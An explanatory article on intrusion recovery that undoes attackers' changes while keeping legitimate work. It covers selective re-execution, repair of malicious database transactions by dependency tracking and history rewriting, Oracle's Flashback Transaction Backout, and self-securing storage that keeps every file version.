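# Intrusion recovery that undoes an attacker's changes and keeps legitimate work

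## Why restoring a backup is not enough, and what selective recovery does

Intrusion recovery returns a computer system to a sound state after a break-in. The usual method is to wipe the affected machine and restore a backup from before the break-in. In selective recovery, a research alternative, the system keeps a detailed record of what its users and programs do. After a break-in, a repair program uses that record to remove the intruder's changes and their effects while keeping what authorised users did in the meantime.

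The main problem with restoring a backup is that a break-in may have happened long before anyone noticed it. Intruders often try to stay hidden, and Kim, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010) that a user can take days or weeks to discover a break-in. Suppose an office backs up its server every night and learns on 22 March that someone got in on the 1st. Every backup since then may contain the intruder's changes, so the newest copy the office can trust is three weeks old. Restoring it removes the intruder's changes, but also three weeks of documents, orders and new accounts. Staff can copy good files back by hand, but they have to judge file by file what the intruder touched.

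*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The recovery measures it lists include restoring a clean backup, rebuilding the system, replacing tampered files with good copies, patching software and changing passwords. Responders should check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and should weigh timeliness, precision and reliability, for example when considering "restoring only the affected files versus restoring all files". The guide offers no technique for identifying the affected files. It deliberately omits operational detail, on the ground that such detail changes too often for a static document.

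For more on recovery, NIST's current incident guide refers readers to *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016). *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* treats restoring data from a backup as one of the simplest cases and advises organisations to write playbooks, step-by-step plans for particular kinds of incident, before they need them. According to Nelson and colleagues, recovery usually took a day or two when NIST's previous incident guide came out in 2012, and now often takes weeks or months.

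Some measures take less effort than a full restore, but Kim and colleagues explain where they fall short. Anti-virus tools can reverse the changes that known malware usually makes, but they may be unable to restore a file that the malware overwrote, and they miss changes an intruder made by hand. An administrator could also return a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to an earlier checkpoint and replay the legitimate network traffic. But some of that traffic may depend, perhaps subtly, on traffic the administrator left out, and the replay then causes conflicts that a person has to resolve.

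### The state that recovery aims for

Restoring a backup returns the machine to its state at the last clean checkpoint. Selective recovery tries to find the state the machine would have reached from that checkpoint if the attacker's actions had never happened and all the legitimate actions had run in their original order. The machine may never have been in that state before. A legitimate action is one by an authorised user or program that recovery should preserve.

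The administrator only has to name the intrusion point, not list all of A by hand. The intrusion point is the earliest attacker action that recovery should undo, such as a network connection or a web request. The attacker's later actions depended on getting in, so undoing the intrusion point undoes them too.

A small example from Kim and colleagues shows what makes this hard. Three things happen on a Linux machine:

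1. Eve, an intruder, adds an account for herself to the password file, which lists the machine's users.
2. An administrator creates an account for Alice. The command reads the password file and writes it back with a line for Alice.
3. Alice logs in. The login program reads the password file to find her entry.

Eve's line in the file is a direct effect of the attack. Indirect effects are the changes the attack causes in the results of later actions. If the command in step 2 assigns account numbers in sequence, Alice's number is one higher than it would have been without Eve. In a fuller version of the story, Eve also tampers with a shared program that turns LaTeX source files into PDFs. Every document an honest user then makes with that program is an indirect effect, and so is anything built from those documents.

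To find indirect effects, the system must have recorded dependencies. One action depends on another if it read, or could have read, what the other wrote. Step 2 depends on step 1, and step 3 depends on both. An action history graph is a log of actions and the objects they read and wrote, arranged so that one can trace effects forward from any action.

Suppose the repair program marks Eve's action as tainted and spreads the taint along every dependency. Step 2 becomes tainted, and so does Alice's login. If the program then reverts everything tainted, it removes Alice's account along with Eve's. Wrongly undoing a legitimate change is called a false positive. The administrator could instead set the program to ignore dependencies that run through the password file. Alice's account would then survive, but so might anything Eve achieved through the file. An attacker's effect that recovery leaves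 in place is called a false negative.

The difficulty arises partly because recorded links are a poor guide to what mattered. The login program read the whole password file but used only Alice's line, which Eve never changed. The link from Eve to the login is therefore a false dependency, meaning that it is in the log but nothing Eve changed affected the login. Shared directories create many false dependencies. If the log treats the temporary directory as a single object, nearly every program on the machine appears to depend on every other.

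Selective re-execution avoids this problem by rerunning only the legitimate actions whose inputs changed once the attack was removed. Here the repair program would remove Eve's line, recreate Alice's account in the clean file, and check whether the login program would still find the same entry for her. If it would, her login needs no repair, but if her account number has changed, the repair has to extend to the login too.

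### When that state is not unique, or does not exist

The definition assumes that rerunning an action has only one possible result. Many programs give a different result on a second run because they use the time of day or random numbers, or because two programs access the same file in a different order. A remote login is hard to rerun because the two computers negotiate new cryptographic keys for each connection, and Alice's computer is not available to take part during a repair.

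Users' actions are even harder to replay. Suppose a user reads an email and deletes it, and repair later changes the email's contents. She might have kept the repaired version, but no one can tell from the log. The recovery goal keeps users' recorded actions fixed, although some users would have acted differently without the attack. More than one final state can therefore be considered correct, and in practice a recovery system produces a plausible one.

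Sometimes recovery cannot undo the attack and keep all the legitimate work. If an attacker created a wiki page and an honest user then edited it, undoing the attack removes the page and leaves the edit with nothing to apply to. This is called a conflict, meaning that a legitimate action cannot be repeated after repair because something it relied on has gone or changed. A milder conflict occurs when the attacker and a legitimate user both changed the same line of a file. The software can detect this, but a person usually has to decide what the line should be.

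### The common steps

Recovery systems differ a good deal in their machinery, but most go through roughly the same sequence.

1. While the machine runs normally, software logs actions and what they read and wrote, and saves copies of files or database tables from time to time.
2. After someone notices the attack, an administrator works back from the symptoms to the intrusion point.
3. The repair program traces effects forward from there.
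4. It performs a rollback of the affected objects, returning each file or table row to an earlier saved version.
5. It repeats the legitimate work that the rollback took away.
6. It settles the conflicts it can and hands the rest to a person.

Designs differ most in the third and fifth steps. Some systems trace dependencies between database transactions. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, a tool that reverts tainted file operations and keeps the others. Retro, by Kim and colleagues, relies on selective re-execution.

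No rollback can undo an external effect, one that lies outside the recorded system, such as a sent email, a payment or a disclosed customer list. Recovery can at most take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. Retro, for example, sends a user the differences between the old and new versions of a terminal session if repair has changed what the user saw. The University of Washington's lecture notes *undo & selective replay* give the examples of cancelling orders after the "Flash Crash" of 2010 and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Credit monitoring may help the victims, but it does not make the data secret again.

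### An early design: the undoable email store

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an early system of this kind for a mail server. The system was meant mainly for mistakes by the server's own staff, and the paper cites earlier work that attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. A misconfigured spam filter may lose mail for hours before the operator notices, and restoring a backup would lose more.

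Their procedure has three steps: rewind, repair and replay. Rewind returns everything stored on the server, including the operating system, to a point before the damage. During repair, the operator may change anything, from a single setting to the mail software. Replay then repeats the users' mail operations on the repaired server.

A proxy, a program that sits between the users and the server, translates their requests into 13 kinds of command, which Brown and Patterson call verbs, and the log stores these verbs. A verb records the intent of a request, such as "delete this message", and a permanent label for the message, but not how the server carried out the request on disk. A corrected or entirely different mail program can therefore execute the same verbs when the log is replayed.

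The replayed history can contradict what users have already seen. To catch this, the system stores a fingerprint of the output that each verb showed a user and compares it with the output on replay. It ignores harmless differences, such as a new order of messages. If a message has changed or vanished, the system puts an explanatory note in the mailbox. If mail belongs in a folder that no longer exists, it recreates that folder under a special Lost&Found folder. If a user may have deleted something because of a message that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide.

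The system handles bounce messages (notices to a sender that delivery failed) differently. It sends a provisional notice at once but holds back the final one, typically for four hours, so that the operator can correct a fault and deliver the mail. Once the final notice has gone out, replay must not deliver the message, because nobody knows what the sender did in response.

Recording added little overhead. Under a simulated load of 10,000 users, it added between 62 milliseconds, for an empty mail-delivery session, and 484 milliseconds, for the median mail-reading session. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120 GB disk would hold three weeks of log for that many users. Repair was slow. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround in the storage layer, and replay ran at only about 1.3 times the rate at which requests originally arrived. At that speed, replaying a lost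 day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours, during which new mail would wait and users could read but not change their mailboxes.

Brown and Patterson suggested that the same procedure could "perhaps even" remove the damage from a hacker or a virus. Kim and colleagues reject this for an attacker who works outside the verbs, for example by exploiting a flaw in the mail software or by guessing the administrator's password and logging in directly. Rewinding the whole disk does wipe out such an intruder's files, but the log has no entry for the intruder's login session, so the operator cannot use it to tell when the attack began or which legitimate work it touched. The log also has no entries for legitimate work outside the mail commands. The 13 verbs do not include creating an account, so in the earlier example rewinding would delete Alice's account, and her mail operations would fail on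 replay unless the operator had recreated the account by hand. An intruder who stays inside the verbs is also a problem, because mail commands sent with a stolen password look like any others, and replay would repeat them unless the operator had found and removed each one.

### What these systems take for granted

Later designs cover the whole machine, which closes some of those gaps, but they still rely on two assumptions. One is that somebody detects the attack, since recovery software generally starts from a suspicious file or connection that a person or a separate detection tool has identified. Detection has to happen within the recovery window, the period for which the system keeps old versions and logs. Recovery needs both, because a log is useful only with a saved copy that is older than it. An attacker who knows about the system could break in and then wait until the window has passed.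 Kim and colleagues reply that waiting would slow attackers down greatly, and that the administrator may still be able to undo whatever the attacker does afterward.

The other assumption is that the attacker cannot alter the record. In the full version of Kim and colleagues' example, Eve gains complete administrative control of the machine, and one of the first things she does is delete the last hour of the ordinary system log. A recovery log that she could edit as easily would be worthless. They therefore assume that she cannot tamper with the kernel (the core of the operating system), the file system, the saved copies or the recovery log, which is a strong assumption about an intruder with administrative control. To justify it, they rely on other people's techniques for hardening the kernel. Brown and Patterson's system was less exposed in this respect, because in their tests the proxy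 that kept the log ran on a different machine from the mail server.

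## Malicious transactions in a database

Databases already record some of the information that selective recovery needs. A database groups the reads and writes of each request into a transaction, a unit of work that takes effect completely or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, takes money out of one account and adds it to another, and a power failure halfway through must not leave only one of those changes. The database therefore logs each change, usually with the values before and after it. When a transaction finishes its work, it commits, and the database then treats its changes as permanent.

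After a crash, the database uses the log to reverse uncommitted transactions and preserve committed ones. It therefore also preserves an attacker's transaction that committed normally. Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001), in *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, explain why a database's other safeguards often fail as well. Access controls do not stop an insider, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's account. Integrity constraints, which limit the values a table may hold, do not catch a false but plausible salary. Replication automatically copies changes to other sites, including the damage. Bai, Yu and Liu (2008) also list the threat of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input such as a web form.

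The conventional way to undo a committed transaction without restoring a backup is to run a compensating transaction, such as one that subtracts a sum the attacker added. Someone who knows the application well has to write it, and it does not correct other transactions that used the false sum in the meantime.

### Finding the affected transactions

A transaction reads from an earlier one if it reads an item that the earlier one wrote and that no other transaction has changed in between. This reads-from relation is the database version of a dependency. The affected set contains every legitimate transaction that reads from a malicious one, either directly or through a chain of such links. The repair undoes the malicious and affected transactions and keeps the rest.

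Suppose a database holds four numbers, A = 100, B = 50, C = 20 and D = 10, and runs five transactions in order:

1. T1, which is malicious, adds 900 to A.
2. T2 adds 5 to C.
3. T3 adds A/10 to B.
4. T4 adds B/10 to D.
5. T5 doubles C.

T3 reads A from T1, and T4 reads B from T3, so both are affected. T4 doesn't use A, but the false balance reaches it through B. T2 and T5 use only C, so they are unaffected. The table shows what different repairs would leave behind.

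| State of the database | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before T1 (also the backup) | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| After all five transactions | 1000 | 150 | 50 | 25 |
| After undoing T1 only | 100 | 150 | 50 | 25 |
| After undoing T1, T3 and T4 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| After running T3 and T4 again | 100 | 60 | 50 | 16 |

Restoring the backup would lose T2 and T5 along with the attack. Undoing only T1 would leave B and D inflated. Undoing T1, T2 and T5 removes the damage and keeps C at 50, but T2 and T5 were legitimate, so they must be rerun to restore them with the right amounts.

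The algorithms of Jajodia and colleagues undo transactions but do not rerun them. Rerunning a transaction requires its program and original inputs, and can cause a conflict. If T3 had been a withdrawal of 500 from A, it would have succeeded against the false balance of 1000 but would fail when rerun against the true balance of 100, even though the customer would already have the cash. Warp, a later system for web applications, does keep old row versions and re-execute queries.

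A repair can keep a legitimate transaction whose only link to the attack is that it changed data the attacker had already read. Suppose a malicious transaction reads a stock count, and a legitimate sale then lowers the count. The repair can leave the sale alone because nothing passed from the attacker to the sale. Jajodia and colleagues illustrate this with a history of twelve transactions, two of them malicious. Four others are affected and six survive, including some that overwrote items the removed transactions had read.

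### Repair with the database offline

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published their repair algorithms in the journal paper *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), and the 2001 report covers the same work. In the simplest case, nobody is using the database, and its log includes reads as well as writes. An administrator or a detection tool supplies the list of malicious transactions, and the repair program goes through the log twice.

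1. It scans forward from the first malicious transaction and keeps a list of damaged items. Whatever a malicious transaction wrote goes on the list. A legitimate transaction that read a listed item is affected, and whatever it wrote goes on the list too.
2. It scans backward from the end of the log and, for each change by a malicious or affected transaction, puts back the earlier value.

In the example, the forward scan lists A at T1, B at T3 and D at T4. The backward scan then sets D to 10, B to 50 and A to 100. If several of these transactions changed the same item, going backward ensures that the last value the program restores is the one from before the damage began.

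The method assumes that there are no blind writes, so a transaction always reads an item before changing it. Every later transaction that changes a damaged item is then affected too, and restoring the item's old value cannot erase a sound one. Real applications contain blind writes. If an attacker corrupts a price and a manager then enters a new one without the program reading the corrupted one, the new price is sound, and restoring the price from before the attack would be a false positive. The history-rewriting algorithms described below make the same assumption, but Jajodia and colleagues write that these algorithms could be adapted to blind writes, though the presentation would be more complicated.

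An attacker may also damage data in order to force the database offline, and users lose the service for as long as the repair takes. Jajodia and colleagues call this offline repair "coldstart" recovery. They distinguish it from "warmstart" recovery, in which people can keep using the database with reduced service, and "hotstart" recovery, which users do not notice.

### Repair while people keep using it

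If users run new transactions during the repair, the log keeps growing while the program reads it, and damage can continue to spread. Suppose the repair program in the example has reached T3 but has not yet restored D when a new transaction, T6, adds D/5 to C. T6 reads D's inflated value of 25 and adds 5 to C, which was undamaged until then. A transaction already in progress can also spread damage after the program has identified it as affected, because it may still write results based on values it read earlier.

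The online algorithm therefore identifies and undoes transactions as it moves forward through the log. For each malicious or affected transaction, it builds an undo transaction, which the database schedules alongside the users' work. Undoing transactions in forward order can restore a damaged value, a problem the offline version avoids. Suppose T1 changed the balance of A from 100 to 1000, and a customer then deposited 5, bringing it to 1005. Undoing T1 sets A back to 100, but if the algorithm then undoes the deposit by restoring the value logged just before it, A returns to 1000. To prevent this, the algorithm has to keep track of which items it has already cleaned.

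It is also harder to tell when the repair has finished. The program can stop only when it has undone every malicious and affected transaction it found and no remaining transaction could have been affected. Even at the current end of the log, it must wait if a transaction that read a damaged item is still running. If the detector reports another attack during the repair, the program goes back to the first malicious or affected transaction that it has not repaired and starts a new round. *ODAM*, by Luenam and Liu, describes an implementation of this approach for a commercial database, which starts from the malicious transactions that an intrusion detector reports.

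The amount of damage to repair depends a good deal on how quickly someone detects the attack. Liu and Jajodia, in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, argue that accurate detection usually takes time, and that damage spreads while the detector gathers evidence. They propose blocking access to everything the attack might have damaged, then releasing items as the analysis clears them. This stops further spread, but users temporarily lose access to some undamaged data. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) attributes prolonged recovery to dependencies between transactions, and proposes managing intrusions by partitioning the data.

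### Saving affected transactions by reordering history

The affected set can include work that should be kept. For example, the customer's deposit of 5 into A is affected because it read a balance that T1 had written. But the customer is owed 5 whatever the balance was, so undoing the deposit would be a false positive.

*Rewriting histories* (Liu, Ammann and Jajodia, 2000) presents algorithms that reorder the recorded history of transactions, moving as many legitimate ones as possible ahead of the first malicious one. The repair then removes that transaction and any still after it. The reordering doesn't change the database itself, but the rewritten history must end in the same state as the original so that the program can use it to work out what to remove from the database.

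The basic test for a swap is whether one transaction "can follow" another. A transaction T can move to after a transaction R if R reads nothing that T wrote:

writes(T) ∩ reads(R) = ∅

In the five-transaction example, T1 can follow T2 because T1 wrote A and T2 read only C. T1, T3 and T4 can all follow T5 for the same reason. The rewritten order is T2, T5, T1, T3, T4, and the repair removes the last three. Liu, Ammann and Jajodia prove that this test, used alone, saves exactly the same transactions as the reads-from method.

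Swapping two transactions can still alter the outcome if the later one changed something the earlier one had read. Suppose a malicious transaction increases y only if x is above zero, and a legitimate transaction then lowers x from 1 to 0. The legitimate one can be moved first, since it read nothing the attacker wrote. But x would then already be 0 when the malicious transaction ran, so y would stay unchanged, whereas in the actual database it increased. The algorithm prevents this by attaching a "fix" to the malicious transaction, a record that it read x as 1. In the rewritten history, the malicious transaction uses that value instead of the current one.

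The gain comes from a further test, called "can precede", based on what the transactions compute. A legitimate transaction can move ahead of a malicious or affected one if both orders give the same final state for any starting state and any values in the fix. The deposit passes this test because adding 900 and then 5 gives the same balance as adding 5 and then 900. T3 fails because it adds a tenth of A to B, so its result depends on whether T1 has already inflated A.

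The requirement about fixes is there because a fix can spoil a swap that would otherwise be harmless. One of the examples in the 2001 report has three transactions:

1. The first adds 100 to x if y is above 200, and otherwise doubles x.
2. The second adds 100 to y.
3. The third subtracts 10 from x if y is above 200, and otherwise halves x.

If y stays the same, the first and third transactions can run in either order. Starting from x = 100 and y = 150, the first transaction doubles x to 200, the second raises y to 250, and the third subtracts 10 from x, leaving 190. If the second transaction moves to the front, a fix attached to the first lets it still read y as 150. But if the third also moves ahead of the first, it subtracts 10 before x is doubled and x ends at 180, so the algorithm must reject that swap.

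After reordering, the repair must remove the malicious transactions without disturbing the work it has saved. Restoring old values from the log is no longer enough, because undoing T1 this way sets A back to 100 and erases the deposit. To get 105, the program can follow the undo with an "undo-repair action", which repeats only the part of the deposit that the undo erased, or it can instead run a compensating transaction that subtracts 900 from 1005.

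Compensation must also use the values in the fixes. If an attacker's transaction added 100 to x because u was 15, and u has since fallen to −5, the compensating transaction must use the original 15. If it checks the current u instead, it may wrongly do nothing.

The algorithms can also use two relationships between transactions. A later transaction "covers" an earlier one if the final state would be the same without the earlier one, as when a manager resets a price to 40 regardless of what the attacker had done to it. It "inverts" the earlier one if the two together leave the database unchanged. Jajodia and colleagues prove that adding the can-precede test saves at least as many transactions as the reads-from method, and sometimes more, and that adding covering and inverting may save still more.

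These proofs show which transactions the method can save, but the number saved in practice depends on the application. Many deposits and stock adjustments can be reordered without changing the result, but few transactions can be when each calculates its result from earlier balances. Someone must also determine in advance which transaction programs can be reordered, and supply either compensating transactions or code simple enough for the recovery program to extract undo-repair actions from it. The extraction method assumes, for instance, that a transaction changes each item at most once. Jajodia and colleagues suggest building on sagas, which are long transactions that developers have split into steps, nearly all of which already have a compensating transaction. Sagas can run on an existing database without changes to its internals.

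### Recording what transactions read

All these methods need a record of what each transaction read, and ordinary databases do not keep one. Crash recovery does not need it, because reads do not change data. In the five-transaction example, an ordinary log would show that T3 changed B from 50 to 150, but not that T3 had read A.

The most direct solution is to log reads as well, in the main log or a separate one. This can add a lot of logging, since a transaction may read thousands of rows to change one. Jajodia and colleagues also describe a way to avoid recording reads at run time. Many applications send the database only a fixed set of transaction programs, such as "place an order" or "record a payment". An analyst can study each program beforehand and write a template of the items it reads, to be filled in with the inputs from each run. The attacker's own transactions do not need a template,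 because they are malicious whatever they read and the log already shows what they wrote. But the templates do not cover queries that an employee types directly into the database, so if that employee acted on damaged data, the repair may miss the resulting changes.

*Design, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Repairable Database Management System* (Chiueh and Pilania, 2005) describes Phoenix, a modified version of the open-source database PostgreSQL that records dependencies between transactions while the database runs. Phoenix stores these dependencies permanently and uses them after an attack to choose which transactions to undo. It gets the old values from the database's standard logs. Storing dependencies takes much less space than storing every value read. PostgreSQL already marks each row version with the transaction that created it, so when another transaction reads the row, the database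 can in principle identify the dependency from the row itself.

Chiueh and Pilania measured Phoenix's overhead with TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates order processing at a wholesale supplier. Phoenix increased response time by less than 5% and reduced throughput by less than 8%. Many organisations could accept this overhead, although it comes from a single benchmark. TPC-C consists mostly of short transactions, and an application that often scans large tables would create more links and probably have higher overhead. Phoenix also repaired the database at least ten times faster than a manual repair, though manual repair is fairly easy to beat on speed.

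Recording links between transactions does not guarantee that they are the right links. A later system, Blastema, which Chiueh and Bajpai (2008) built for the Oracle 9.2.0 database, tackles errors in both directions. It tracks dependencies at a finer grain to eliminate false ones, like the link from Eve to Alice's login through the password file. It also recognises two kinds of real dependency that simpler tracking misses:

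- In a phantom dependency, the attack changes which rows a query finds. If an attacker deletes an unpaid invoice and a clerk's program then totals the unpaid invoices, the total is wrong although the program never read a row the attacker wrote.
- Application data sharing occurs when a program carries a value from one transaction to another in its own memory. A web shop may read a corrupted price in one transaction and write the customer's order in the next, and the database has no record that the order used that price.

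Missing a dependency between transactions is usually worse than recording a false one. It leaves damage in a database that its owners now believe to be clean, and later transactions may read the damaged data after the repair has ended. A false dependency makes the repair undo some legitimate work, but a rerun may recover it.

### What a commercial database offers

Oracle's commercial database offers some of these ideas. According to Oracle's documentation, the TRANSACTION_BACKOUT procedure, part of the Flashback Transaction feature, undoes a committed transaction and its dependents while the database stays online. It creates compensating transactions from undo data, the old values that the database saves when a transaction changes data. The current documentation for Oracle AI Database still includes the feature, and Oracle presents its Flashback tools as a remedy for both malicious and accidental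 changes.

Oracle's definition of a dependent transaction is much narrower than the reads-from relation. It covers three cases:

- A later transaction changed the same row.
- A later transaction inserted a row with the same primary key (the value that uniquely identifies a row) as one that the earlier transaction had deleted.
- The earlier transaction changed a value that a foreign key (a column whose values must match entries in another table) refers to, and the later one changed a value in that column.

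None of these involves merely reading a value. If A, B, C and D are separate rows with no such keys between them, T1 has no dependents under Oracle's rules. Backing out T1 sets A to 100 but leaves B at 150 and D at 25, so the damage in B and D counts as two false negatives. The administrator would have to find out some other way that T3 and T4 had used the false balance, and name them too.

The procedure has four options for handling the dependents it does find, whose names appear in TechTarget's *How to perform Oracle Flashback Transaction Queries*:

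- CASCADE undoes the chosen transactions and all their dependents, starting with the dependents.
- NOCASCADE, the default, reports an error if there are any dependents.
- NOCASCADE_FORCE undoes the chosen transactions and ignores the dependents.
- NONCONFLICT_ONLY undoes changes only in rows where there is no conflict, so part of a malicious transaction may remain.

The customer's deposit of 5 into A shows how these options differ from history rewriting. The deposit changed the same row as T1, so Oracle treats it as a dependent. CASCADE would remove it, NOCASCADE would stop with an error, and NONCONFLICT_ONLY would leave A at 1005. NOCASCADE_FORCE would probably set A to 100 and erase the deposit, judging by an example in Oracle's documentation. In that example, a transaction raises a salary of 555 by 100, and the undo statement sets the salary to 555 instead of subtracting 100. None of the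 options gives the correct balance of 105, although the administrator could reach it by running the deposit again.

The same example in Oracle's documentation also contains the kind of conflict that the primary-key rule is meant to catch. A mistaken transaction deletes Mike, employee number 111, and a later one gives his number to a new employee, Tom. Oracle can generate a statement that puts Mike back, but the table cannot hold two employees with the same number, so someone has to decide which of them gets a new one.

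TRANSACTION_BACKOUT leaves its changes uncommitted so that the administrator can inspect the result before accepting it. Until the administrator commits or cancels the repair, the procedure holds locks on the rows and tables involved, which keep new dependencies from forming. The locks limit the spread of damage through those rows, but a lock on A does not correct a wrong value that T3 has already copied into B.

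The procedure also cannot undo transactions that changed the structure of tables, or that used Oracle's data types for large objects such as long documents and images. A forced backout can fail because the result would violate a constraint. Oracle's reference page for that error, *OCI-55511*, adds that dependencies can go unnoticed if the administrator has not switched on the right supplemental logging. An organisation therefore has to prepare for this kind of repair before an attack.

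The recovery window depends on how long the database keeps old values. Undo data survives a shutdown, but Oracle retains it only for a limited period. The separate Flashback Data Archive feature can keep the history of chosen tables for much longer, and administrators can use it to look up very old values for a repair.

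## Self-securing storage: keeping every version of every file

Database repair relies on logs and old values stored on a disk, and an intruder who takes over the operating system also controls that disk. In self-securing storage, the storage device keeps the old data and the log. It runs its own software on its own hardware, and an intruder with full control of the operating system still has no command that can destroy the old data or the log.

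In *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed this design and tested it with a prototype called S4. An ordinary disk overwrites or deletes data when the operating system requests it. S4 accepts the same requests, so programs work as usual, but it logs each one and keeps the previous version of any changed data for a guaranteed period. An administrator sets the minimum length of this recovery window, which the paper calls the detection window.

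The design assumes that the storage device is harder to break into than the machines it serves. A server or desktop runs many programs that an intruder might exploit, while the device has a single function and accepts few commands. The prototype was less protected than such a device because it ran as a program on a Linux server.

Some earlier file systems, such as Elephant, also kept old versions, but they ran inside the operating system, where an intruder could bypass them. They also saved a new version only when a program closed a file. S4 saves one at every modification, because a compromised machine can't be trusted to report when a file is finished. If S4 saved versions only on close, an intruder could keep break-in tools in an open file and empty it before closing it, so no saved version would contain them.

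### A write, a delete and an erased log

In *Metadata Efficiency in Versioning File Systems*, Soules, Goodson and colleagues (2003) describe how CVFS, the file system they built for S4, records changes on disk. Suppose a company keeps its supplier list on an S4 device, and an intruder who controls the company's server replaces a supplier's bank account number. The old number is in disk block 7.

1. The server sends the device a write request, with the identity of the user and the machine.
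2. The device checks that this user may change the file. The intruder is using a valid account, so the request passes.
3. The device writes the new data to an empty block, say block 900, and leaves block 7 alone.
4. It adds a journal entry that gives the time and points to both blocks. The current version of the file now uses block 900.
5. It adds the request to an audit log, which only the device can write to.

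The intruder then deletes a contract. The device adds a journal entry with the time of deletion and marks the file as deleted. The contract disappears from the server's directory listing, but its blocks stay on the disk until the recovery window ends.

Finally, the intruder tries to erase the evidence by emptying the server's login log. The device saves a full copy of the file's metadata (its size, permissions and the locations of its blocks), then records the new length of zero. The log now looks empty on the server, but an administrator can ask the device for the file as it stood a minute earlier and read the missing lines. The audit log also shows which account and machine sent the request to empty the login log.

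S4 has commands that destroy history. One removes all versions between two times, and another shortens the recovery window. Both require administrative access to the device, which is separate from administrative access to the server. Strunk and colleagues suggest controlling this access with a physical switch on the device or a well-protected cryptographic key.

To restore the supplier list, the administrator saves a copy of the old version as the newest one. This deletes none of the versions in between, so the administrator can also undo a mistaken restoration.

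The device records only what reaches it. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before sending it to the device, so if an intruder creates a file and quickly deletes it, the device may never receive it. The user and machine named in the audit log can also be wrong, because NFS, the file-sharing protocol the prototype supported, does not verify them.

Honest users can no longer delete a file permanently whenever they want. As a compromise, S4 lets them mark a file so that only the device's administrator can retrieve its old versions.

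### Making old versions affordable

S4 uses a log-structured layout, in which the device writes new data to free space instead of overwriting old data. It therefore doesn't have to copy the old version elsewhere before each write, and it can combine many small changes into one larger write. The drawback is that a background program called the cleaner later has to find expired versions and free their space.

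Saving every version of a file's metadata can take a lot of disk space. In a large file, the main metadata record (the inode) points to blocks of pointers, which point to the data. If a program adds one line to a long log file, a conventional versioning system saves a new data block, a new pointer block and a new inode, even though only one pointer has changed in the pointer block and one in the inode. In early experiments, Strunk and colleagues found that modifying a large file this way could increase disk use up to fourfold.

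Journal-based metadata replaces most of these copies with the short journal entry from step 4. The device keeps a full copy of the current metadata and recreates an older version by reversing the journal entries one at a time. This makes old versions slower to read. In the worst case that Soules and colleagues measured, reaching the 60th version back took 350 milliseconds. CVFS limits the delay to about 150 milliseconds by occasionally saving a full copy of the metadata, from which it can start working backward.

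For directories, Soules and colleagues used a different structure, the multiversion b-tree, a search tree in which each entry has a period of validity. If someone deletes a file at 3 p.m., the device keeps its directory entry but marks it as valid until 3 p.m. A search for the directory's contents as of 2 p.m. then includes the file, and a search as of 4 p.m. does not. Old entries could slow down ordinary searches, but in the traffic the team examined, a directory accumulated fewer than 100 of them in a month more than 99% of the time. About 200 entries fit in one disk block, so there was usually no slowdown.

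The team tested both structures by replaying a month of recorded file traffic from a Carnegie Mellon University server, used by about 30 graduate students and faculty, and a week of traffic from Harvard. At Carnegie Mellon, conventional versioning would have needed 123.4 GB for old data and 152.1 GB for its metadata. CVFS reduced the metadata to 4.2 GB, which cut the total by 54%. At Harvard the total fell by 32%, because metadata had taken up a smaller share of the space. The same disk space could therefore hold about 2.2 times as many days of history at Carnegie Mellon and about 1.5 times as many at Harvard.

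Keeping every version still takes more space than taking snapshots, which are copies of the whole file system at set times. With the same compact metadata, hourly snapshots at Carnegie Mellon would have taken about 50 GB, compared with 128 GB for every version. But snapshots miss any file that an intruder creates and deletes between two snapshots, and they lose legitimate work that the intruder destroys before a snapshot has captured it.

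S4 was comparable in speed to ordinary Linux and FreeBSD file servers on two benchmarks, one imitating mail and web services and the other building a software package. The audit log reduced performance by 1% to 3% on these benchmarks, though it slowed the reading of many small files by 7.2%. Cleaning reduced performance by about 50% in the worst case.

Strunk and colleagues nevertheless put the basic overhead of self-securing storage at under 13%. They compare it with a log-structured system that keeps no history but also needs a cleaner. In their example, the cleaning overhead is 43% when current files fill 60% of the disk, and 53% when old versions fill another 20%. They attribute only the 10-point difference to keeping history. An organisation switching from a conventional file system would also incur the other 43 points, unless the cleaner could run while the disk was idle, as they propose.

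### How long the history lasts

The length of the recovery window follows from a simple division:

recovery window = space for old versions ÷ new version data per day

If a device has 2 TB for old versions and users generate 40 GB of new version data a day, the window is 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 days. The 40 GB includes repeated changes to the same data. A program that rewrites a 1 GB file ten times a day can add 10 GB of version data daily, even though the file never grows.

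Strunk and colleagues used the daily write traffic in three earlier studies to estimate how long a window 10 GB of history, a fifth of a large disk at the time, would allow. The table adds the two recordings from the 2003 paper, with windows calculated from the space CVFS needed for those recordings.

| Environment | New version data per day | Time until 10 GB is full |
|---|---|---|
| File system used by a dozen researchers | 110 MB | over 90 days |
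| Distributed file servers, per server | 143 MB | about 70 days |
| Windows NT machines | 1 GB | 10 days |
| Carnegie Mellon recording | about 4.3 GB | about 2.4 days |
| Harvard recording | about 10.8 GB | under 1 day |

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the workload. The 2003 paper repeats the earlier finding that a fifth of a disk can hold several weeks of history, but storing that much history for its own recordings would have taken far more than 10 GB. Disks and the amount of data people write have both grown enormously since then, so administrators have to measure the daily figure for their own systems.

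Storing only the differences between versions, and compressing them, can lengthen the window. When Strunk and colleagues did this with daily copies of their own source code and the files built from it, the same space held five times as much history, which would extend their estimates to between 50 and 470 days. But source code changes little from day to day and compresses well. Video and encrypted files would gain much less.

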